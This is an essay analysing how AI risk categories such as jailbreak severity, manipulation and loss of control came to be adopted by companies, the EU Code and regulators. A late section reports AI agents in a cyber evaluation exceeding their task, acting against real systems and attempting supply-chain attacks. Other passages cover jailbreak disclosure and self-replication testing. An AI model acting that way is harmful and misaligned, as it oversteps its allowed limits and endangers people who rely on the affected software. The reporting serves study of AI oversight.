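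Assessors can also disagree about capability gain. They must decide which tools are widely available and then find out what those tools can do, and a model that fails one assessor's test might pass with another's better prompts. Even trained CVSS users often disagreed about much simpler questions. Anthropic accepts that any method will be imperfect but argues that an approximate level is still useful for communication. That is reasonable if people use the levels to decide which report to read first, but small differences in scoring would matter far more if a government used them to decide which model to ban.

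The scale also covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen has no CJS level. One practical reason to start with cyber misuse is that testers can safely try an exploit on an isolated computer, but can't release a pathogen to see whether the instructions work. Extending the same axes to biology unchanged might give poor results, because a jailbreak that unlocked only one recipe would score low for breadth even if that recipe could cause a pandemic. Anthropic lets assessors raise a level, which would help, but the most important cases would then depend on their discretion.

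Another objection is that the draft leaves out how a customer uses the model. Resilient Cyber compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live computer systems on its own. The same jailbreak could only embarrass the first company but shut down the second, yet its CJS level would be the same. Developers can't know every customer's circumstances. They could publish a general level for customers to adjust, but most CVSS users never made such adjustments. AI companies are also copying the general design of CVSS just as one of its most important users has switched to another system. The newsletter reports that a new CISA directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced the federal patching rules based on CVSS with the SSVC decision tree.

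### Outside researchers and the right to disagree

A severity score is of little use if the people who find jailbreaks can't report them. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) presented a proposal by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. They found that many researchers don't report flaws in AI systems because they lack legal protection and a suitable channel. Others tell only one developer, even when the flaw affects several companies.

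The group designed a standard report form and wrote legal terms that companies could adopt to protect researchers acting in good faith. It also recommended bounties for reporting flaws and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to every company affected. Software security has had such organisations, including CERT/CC, for decades.

Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, including bounties for those involving CBRN weapons. Anthropic's new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, accepts reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

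Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release, so he has better access than most researchers. He says companies still dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings, set their own timetables for fixing safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI has an interest in giving outside testers more influence, but the complaint is plausible because Anthropic's draft shows how much room there is to disagree about severity.

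Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that she considers critical. The developer replies that a competitor's model can do the same thing, scores capability gain at zero and closes the case. The researcher may have no way to see the tests behind that decision or to appeal it. She could publish the jailbreak to pressure the developer, but this would help attackers. If the developer later accepted that the capability gain was real, the jailbreak would also get the maximum score for discoverability because it had been published.

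The scale therefore gives researchers a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret, but it doesn't ensure that the developer will then take the jailbreak seriously. A coordination centre could help by having an independent expert check the developer's comparison without publishing the technique. Software researchers already have limited protection of this kind because they can appeal to MITRE, as one did in the curl dispute.

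## Who gets their definition adopted, and by what means?

A common claim is that the largest technology companies write the rules for AI, including the lists of risks. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, makes this case about the EU Code. It draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels.

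### Who could speak to the Code's drafters

Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code and let about 1,000 participants send them feedback. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 15 American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported guest list.

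About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops, and insiders said these organisations never received the promised minutes. In their own meetings, they could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

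The European Commission said it had invited providers to the workshops because they were the Code's main addressees, and that everyone could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. That is a fair reason to consult companies closely, since they know which tests are feasible. But the workshops also gave them repeated chances to explain their objections directly to the people revising the text.

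The companies felt outnumbered too. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of overly prescriptive rules and described the working groups as led by members of civil society. Google was right about the numbers, since providers made up roughly 30 of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved. But its complaint was about the number of seats, while the other side's was about access to the drafters.

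The lobbying papers are better evidence of influence than the list of who was invited. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft removed it from the main list. However, the chairs had an independent legal argument for this change, so the companies may have persuaded them or may only have agreed with them.

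In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. If those companies were trying to shorten the list of risks, they had little success. The final text restored "beliefs" to the definition of manipulation and made fundamental rights a compulsory starting point in the search for risks. They may have won more in other parts of the Code.

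### A committee counted through LinkedIn

JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, publishes no list of members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, but the code forbids participants from revealing who else attends.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143 names.

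| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 55 per cent of the members counted (78 of 143). The Commission said there were more than 200 members, so the count misses at least 57 people. If there were exactly 200, the business share would be between 39 per cent (78 of 200), if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent (135 of 200), if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants have more to gain than civil servants from advertising committee work on LinkedIn, so they may be overrepresented in the count. The Commission conceded that industry was in the majority, so the estimate is probably not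 far off.

Business had a majority, but the largest technology companies alone did not. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, in fields as different as telecoms and medical devices. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American firms, and civil society had as many representatives.

Those 13 may still have had a disproportionately large influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. One expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries and then realising that they "all have the same line manager". The trade union and consumer organisations with a guaranteed place on the committee have no vote.

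Attendance figures don't show who wrote the text. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

According to an expert who sat on both the international and European committees, American technology companies pushed hard for the European committee, JTC 21, to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. A Microsoft employee edited both the international text and the European one. The companies lost the main argument because ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the AI Act deals with products. But the dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and the committee agreed to keep the international wording wherever it could.

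The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw propose that the European Commission, rather than the committee, should preside over standards for digital products when those standards cause serious political disagreement (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). This would make it clearer who was responsible for the text, though companies would lobby the Commission instead.

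### How manipulation left one list and joined others

Manipulation is a good test of the claim about company influence because the leading companies and the EU disagreed about it.

| Date | Document | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first framework | Tracks "persuasion" |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | No category |
| November 2024 | First draft of the EU Code | On the main list, as "persuasion and manipulation" |
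| March 2025 | Third draft of the EU Code | On the main list, as "harmful manipulation" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | Drops persuasion |
| July 2025 | Final EU Code | One of the four specified systemic risks |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's third version | Adds a threshold for "harmful manipulation" |
| 2026 | OpenAI's document for regulators | Lists "harmful manipulation", without tiers |

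OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models' persuasiveness against that of humans. A model at the Low level was about as convincing as a poor article, and one at Medium matched a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model at High matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI worried mainly that a model could produce any amount of persuasive content, up to its own level of skill, at almost no cost, whereas strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort.

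OpenAI dropped the category, saying it fit poorly with its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It mentioned its work with C2PA, a group that develops ways to label the origin of digital content, and its support for state legislation on the same subject.

The definition of severe harm had hardly changed, however. The 2023 framework already set the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for many people, and OpenAI had tracked persuasion under it. In 2025 OpenAI added other criteria, such as that the risk be measurable and the harm immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion may well fail those, but OpenAI did not say which.

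The Code's drafters gave a different kind of reason in the final text, which the European Commission published. They warned that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, especially over long conversations in which people cannot tell that a model is influencing them.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's new threshold as building on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. It did not mention the Code, which Google had promised to sign less than two months earlier.

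### Testing people or watching accounts

Signatories of the Code then had to decide how to assess the risk, and in 2026 Google and OpenAI chose different methods. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reported nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers recorded each person's attitude to a question about money or health, then randomly assigned people to receive information without any AI, talk to a model instructed to manipulate them, or talk to a model that had a goal but no such instruction. They then measured attitudes again and observed what people chose to do, for example in a simulated investment.

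Suppose 200 of 1,000 people choose a bad investment after reading ordinary information, and 260 of 1,000 do so after talking to the manipulative model. The model has raised the rate by six percentage points. But King found that success in one subject did not predict success in another, and the models were least effective on health. The six-point increase would therefore be little help in predicting how the same model would affect voters.

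OpenAI prefers monitoring after release, which is better suited to finding networks of fake accounts. This monitoring is less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because the evidence comes only once people are using it.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI are closer in their views on manipulation than their documents suggest. Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory, and a model reaches it only if it could cause additional harm "at severe scale". The company recommends only moderate security against theft for such a model because manipulation does its damage slowly and society has ways to defend itself. OpenAI left persuasion out of its framework for similar reasons.

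### Did the law lead the companies?

OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements because of those requirements. Its own framework, which it held to at the same time, leaves manipulation out, so a change of mind about the danger cannot explain the difference.

Google's case is harder to judge because it has a single framework, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out. The wording suggests the Code had some influence. The September 2025 update uses the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation", and, like the Code, refers to beliefs, behaviour and high stakes. In the same announcement, Flynn and colleagues describe models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is very close to the Code's definition of loss of control. By April 2026 the framework also used the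 AI Act's term "high-impact capabilities". But Google DeepMind had studied manipulation before it signed, and its researchers may have helped shape the drafters' vocabulary.

CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates that draft to 11 March 2025. The draft publicly proposed making the assessment of persuasion compulsory. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five weeks later, but the drafters kept the category. They can't have been copying the leading companies' lists at the time, because persuasion was also missing from the other companies' similar frameworks, as Zvi noted in May 2025.

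The dates don't prove where the drafters got the idea. OpenAI had published its persuasion category eleven months before the first draft, but the AI Act's recital already mentioned disinformation. Finding the source would require the drafters' notes or correspondence, like the lobbying papers that revealed Google and Microsoft's shared wording on discrimination.

### Five sources of influence

| Source of influence | Evidence | Limit |
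|---|---|---|
| Being first | The EU Code's tiers have the same form as the first companies' capability thresholds | OpenAI was also first to track persuasion, and its rivals did not follow at the time |
| Supplying the measurements | Google DeepMind has published everything others need to repeat its manipulation studies | OpenAI prefers monitoring |
| Holding the drafting pen | The Code's chairs kept manipulation after OpenAI had dropped it | They needed a text that companies would sign |
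| Political control of an agency | The Trump administration told NIST to remove misinformation and two other subjects from its risk framework | More than a year later, the old version was still in force |
| Refusing to take part | Meta warned that it would not sign without significant changes, and the next draft was weaker in several places | Meta refused anyway, and the AI Act still applies to it |

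The drafters prevailed on manipulation. Similarly, two of the people who ran the CVE list came up with the compromise over "exposures". But because the Code is voluntary, its drafters had to concede enough to get the companies to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without their signatures.

This makes refusal a useful threat for a large developer but a poor one for almost anybody else. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, also walked out of the process, but because the Code did not depend on its signature, the organisation mostly just lost its chance to comment. The effect of Meta's threat is hard to separate from that of other pressures, because Google had also cast doubt on its own participation and the US government was criticising EU technology rules at the same time.

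Political control can work quickly. The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute and narrowed its mission less than five months after President Trump took office. Such changes are also easy to undo, because the next administration can issue new instructions.

Measurement may become more important. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluations, and Google DeepMind describes its toolkit as the first validated by experiment. If the AI Office came to expect comparable tests, "harmful manipulation" might in practice mean what the toolkit can detect, which is one model changing one person's mind in a conversation. The Code's definition would stay the same, but a campaign that uses thousands of accounts to repeat the same claim would get less attention.

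### Did specialists simply agree?

Another possible explanation is that the shared categories were adopted on their merits, because specialists independently judged those harms to be the gravest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, gives this some support. In it, 73 per cent considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI might let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 79 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The Chinese committee TC260 also included weapons and loss of control in its framework, though it had no obligation to follow Western companies.

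But the same survey makes it hard to explain what the lists leave out. The spread of false information drew the most concern, at 86 per cent, and 71 per cent of respondents were seriously concerned that AI would worsen economic inequality. Neither is listed separately among the Code's four risks. The respondents were also experts in AI, not in epidemics or elections, and they rated scenarios that the survey's designers had chosen.

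The official lists that agree with each other are not fully independent either. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists industry best practice and providers' expertise among its influences, and TC260 wrote its framework after the Western companies had published theirs. Not all specialists outside the largest companies agreed with the selection. Hugging Face repeated its objections after the third draft.

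Expert judgement therefore explains fairly well why weapons and cyberattacks are on nearly every list, but not why inequality is missing from most of the official ones. That omission has more to do with the scope of the documents, which depends partly on the word "frontier".

### The argument over "frontier AI"

The British government helped spread the term "frontier AI" in 2023 by using it for a taskforce and at its AI Safety Summit. In *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), the AI ethics researcher Gina Helfrich argued that people should reject the term because it adds to the hype around AI and draws attention to speculative catastrophes instead of harms that people already suffer. She also criticised the metaphor for its colonial associations, since settlers used "frontier" for land where other people already lived.

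The Code gives some support to her concern about attention, because a harm that older models also cause can hardly count as specific to the most advanced models, however many people it affects.

A defender of the term "frontier" can reply that the most advanced models need a name because they can do things that others cannot. A narrow scope spares smaller developers from tests designed for much more powerful systems. The AI Act reaches a similar result without the metaphor by defining systemic risk through "high-impact capabilities". Replacing the word "frontier" would leave this capability condition in place, so critics who want discrimination back on the main list would do better to challenge the condition.

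## Do the adopted categories fix what is tested, funded and regulated?

It is hard to measure whether the EU Code's four risks have changed what developers, funders or regulators do, because companies were testing for biological and cyber misuse before officials adopted those categories. A good study would compare developers that signed the Code with similar ones that did not, before and after July 2025. Most research so far counts what tests or documents cover, which can reveal a gap but not its cause.

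### What public benchmarks cover

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted the 194,955 questions in six benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They chose most of the six from the public reports of five large developers. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the researchers then used the language model whose labels best matched the experts' to label the whole set.

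| Risk in the Code | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

The figure for manipulation is misleading. The Code does not specify which capabilities belong to which risk, so the researchers decided this themselves. They counted questions about hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and social bias as evidence about manipulation, and these make up 94 per cent of the manipulation total. But a model can get a history question wrong without manipulating anyone. The loss of control figure has the same problem, since 813 of its 844 questions concern "misalignment", and most of those test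 knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The study also left out some relevant tests, including SecureBio's biology tests, on which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results. The researchers also could not include confidential testing by outside evaluators. Their results show that popular public benchmarks provide little information about the Code's risks, but they do not show that developers ignore those risks. All six benchmarks in the study are older than the final Code, so the study is better read as a baseline than as a measure of the Code's effect.

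Ease of scoring explains much of the pattern. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. For 166 of them, the main or only result was a pass rate, which counts an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

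Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9 per cent of hateful requests and 2.2 per cent of those about self-harm. In a collection of real conversations, hateful requests made up 0.14 per cent of the total and self-harm requests 0.05 per cent. The expected failures are therefore about 7 for hateful requests and 1 for self-harm per 100,000 requests of all kinds, a much wider gap than the one between the failure rates. This method is useful for everyday harms, but it would give very little weight to requests for help with a pathogen, which are rare and potentially catastrophic, so a developer would still need a separate estimate of severity.

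### Tests under the Code's headings

By September 2026 researchers had built a public index around the four risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) graded 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. Models may have memorised published questions, so the researchers reworded each one and also placed it in a simulated workplace task. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

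Coverage is still uneven. Of the 12,039 responses that two AI judges both graded, 55 per cent concerned manipulation and 5 per cent loss of control. These figures leave out tests with fixed answers, so they are only a rough guide to the whole index. Manipulation was also the hardest risk to test this way. A human checker thought only two-thirds of the altered manipulation items still tested the original harm, compared with 96 per cent for loss of control.

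The researchers took their headings from the Code but put existing benchmarks under them, so the Code influenced how they grouped and presented the tests more than what the tests measured.

The security company Gray Swan has adopted part of the same vocabulary. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has results for 54 models on chemical misuse and 54 on biological misuse, but only 20 on "reward hacking", which it files under loss of control. Gray Swan uses this term for agents that cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating is relevant evidence, but an agent that fakes a software test may still be easy to shut down, and a low cheating rate doesn't show that people can control a model.

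Government testers cover some of what the popular benchmarks miss. Britain's AI Security Institute published a benchmark for self-replication in April 2025, four months before Prandi and colleagues found no questions on the subject in the six benchmarks they examined. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

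### What developers report, and why

If the official lists diverted attention from other harms, reporting on those harms should have fallen after the lists appeared. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each from 0 to 3 for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. Developers averaged 0.77 and independent evaluators 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers found the independent studies by searching for these subjects.

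Developers' reporting on environmental impact dropped after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined. The EU Code is unlikely to have caused the decline in bias reporting, because its drafters removed discrimination from the main list of risks only in March 2025. The average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for those released in the third, when the final Code appeared without discrimination among its four risks. The second figure covers only 11 models, so a different mix of developers could explain the rise.

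Ten interviews with people at AI developers point to other causes. One interviewee said that bias was "not a priority right now" because of the political climate. Another thought companies had stopped reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. A third said toxic content gets more attention because companies worry about their reputations. One interviewee said evaluations often run only if they help to sell the product, affect business results "or if regulation forces us". This is some of the most direct evidence that a compulsory category could change testing, although it is one person's account.

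NIST's categories have not produced uniform reporting either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for keywords based on NIST's list. It found terms for information security in 288, for CBRN in 256 and for bias in 183. The CBRN count is probably too high, because the search terms included variants of "capability", a common word in model descriptions. Coverage depended largely on which company wrote the document and hardly at all on the model's popularity.

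Even a risk that a developer lists may get little analysis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that worked with outside experts to identify the critical steps in a biological attack, but published no comparable analysis for loss of control. The developer said exact loss-of-control scenarios were speculative and difficult to specify.

### Grants and teams

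Funding is distributed differently from public benchmark questions. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that its Alignment Project had reached £27 million in total funding and chosen its first 60 projects. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, so this money mainly goes to work on loss of control, the risk with the fewest questions in *Bench-2-CoP*.

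The institute had earlier awarded 20 grants for "systemic safety", meant to strengthen society's resilience to AI. Each was worth up to £200,000, so together they came to at most £4 million, about a seventh of the alignment fund. The comparison is imperfect because outside partners contribute to the alignment fund, and two programmes at one institute cannot show how the whole field spends its money.

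The institute's teams also resemble the Code's headings. It has a "Chem-Bio" team, a "Human Influence" team that studies persuasion, and teams working on control. But it was already testing cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities in May 2024, six months before the first draft of the Code. The drafters and the institute more likely drew on the same ideas than copied each other. The institute also studies fraud, child sexual abuse material and AI's effect on workers' productivity, so its work is not limited to the Code's four risks.

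### Twenty-one governance documents

The gaps in regulation seem larger than those in testing. In a 2026 forum post, one author scored 21 governance documents, including the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the companies' own policies, on how well they covered 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including specific provisions and 3 for also providing enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

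The author grouped the risks into eight areas. Alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. On alignment and control, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 and the EU AI Act scored 1.3, although only the Act is binding law. Only 2 per cent of the grouped scores reached 3.

These figures come from one person's coding, which no second coder checked. The average also penalises narrow documents, since a law with strong enforcement against one risk and nothing on the other 28 would score only 0.10 (3 ÷ 29). The author chose documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which probably excluded much of the labour and competition law that deals with economic harm.

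The author's explanation is that governments and companies act on risks they already have tools for, such as safety tests and disclosure rules. This is plausible, but the scores are also consistent with officials having copied the companies' lists, or having independently considered the same risks the most serious.

### When models attacked real systems

The break-ins of 2026 are a better test of the categories because they happened after most of the lists were written. Besides the incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Security Institute had one during a cyber evaluation, in which it gave AI agents the internet access a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and systems. One of the models, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on.

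Most of the documents already had a heading for this behaviour, but their rules did not always apply to a model still in testing.

| Document | What it covered beforehand | Change by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Cyber offence and loss of control, though lawyers disagree about models still in testing | None to the list of risks |
| OpenAI's framework | High and Critical levels of cyber capability | OpenAI began a rewrite in August and set out safeguards by stage of development in November |
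| US guidance on misuse | Deliberate cyberattacks by people, but not accidents | NIST announced separate work on malfunctions and unintended actions |
| China's framework | Loss of human control | Version 3.0 cited models that had broken out of tests |

In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The main gap in the older documents was therefore that their protections began too late.

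A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation. One was that harms and acceptable risks were not defined, but most concerned powers and procedures, such as access to models, controls on training and internal use, and the power to stop a dangerous system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Even if the Institute ranks a risk first, it has no right to test a company's model for it.

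The Code's wording suits agents fairly well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Code covers adaptive learning and collusion between AI systems, both of which matter for agents that work together. But Prandi and colleagues found no questions on collusion in the six benchmarks they examined. Researchers may need months to build a realistic test for a danger that officials can add to a list in one sentence.

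The incidents changed practice faster than the lists had. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of the work about two months after reporting the incident. In late September it published a new evaluation, in which GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute attributes the security changes to the incident, so cause and effect are clearer here than in any of the coverage studies.

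### The conditions that kept CVSS in place

Binding rules, security tools and years of stored ratings all depend on CVSS. The AI categories have some of the same support. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) follows the EU Code, and Emmerson's index publishes grades under the Code's headings.

| Category or scale | Cut-off in a rule that others must follow | Tools built on it | Stored data |
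|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Yes, such as 4.0 for payment cards | Scanners, databases and contracts | About two decades of scores |
| The EU Code's four risks | No, because companies set their own tiers | Templates, an index and parts of a public tracker | Less than two years |
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Yes, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | Mainly the frameworks companies write to comply | Very little |
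| Companies' capability thresholds | Only indirectly, because SB 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own framework | Each company's tests | About three years, but hard to compare |

None of the AI categories meets all three conditions. The EU Code's names have the most shared tools, but no common score or cut-off depends on them. A company can redefine "High" without breaking anyone else's database, whereas if a vendor privately redefined a CVSS score of 7.0, its customers' scanners and contracts would no longer match.

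The strongest evidence against lock-in is how often the documents change, which gives companies little reason to treat today's thresholds as permanent. Anthropic has revised its policy at least six times in about three years, whereas FIRST took eight years to replace CVSS version 2. METR first compared the companies' policies in August 2024, and by December 2025 its comparison had to account for updated frameworks, the EU Code and SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier risks because the technology is changing so quickly.

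Companies can rewrite a threshold many times and keep the category it belongs to, so frequent revision doesn't show that the categories are easy to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all kept biological weapons as a category through every revision. That may be good judgement, since the danger is serious and nobody has shown that removing the category would be better. CVSS has also changed several times and is still hard to replace.

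SB 53's definition is the most likely to become locked in, because its figures are in a statute and a company cannot change them by publishing a new framework. Legislators could borrow wording from SB 1047 to cover cyberattacks in which a criminal approves each step, but they would have to amend the law in California and probably in every state that copied the definition.

The Code's categories could also become much harder to change if a regulator or large buyer required a minimum grade on an index. The grade on Emmerson's dashboard depends partly on how much users choose to count a model's general capability against it. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 if capability has no weight, and about 57 if the two count equally (√(80 × (100 − 60))). A rule would have to fix that weight, and companies would then design their tests and contracts around the resulting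 grade. In a small study of the dashboard, only 10 of 21 users reported understanding what the score did not represent.
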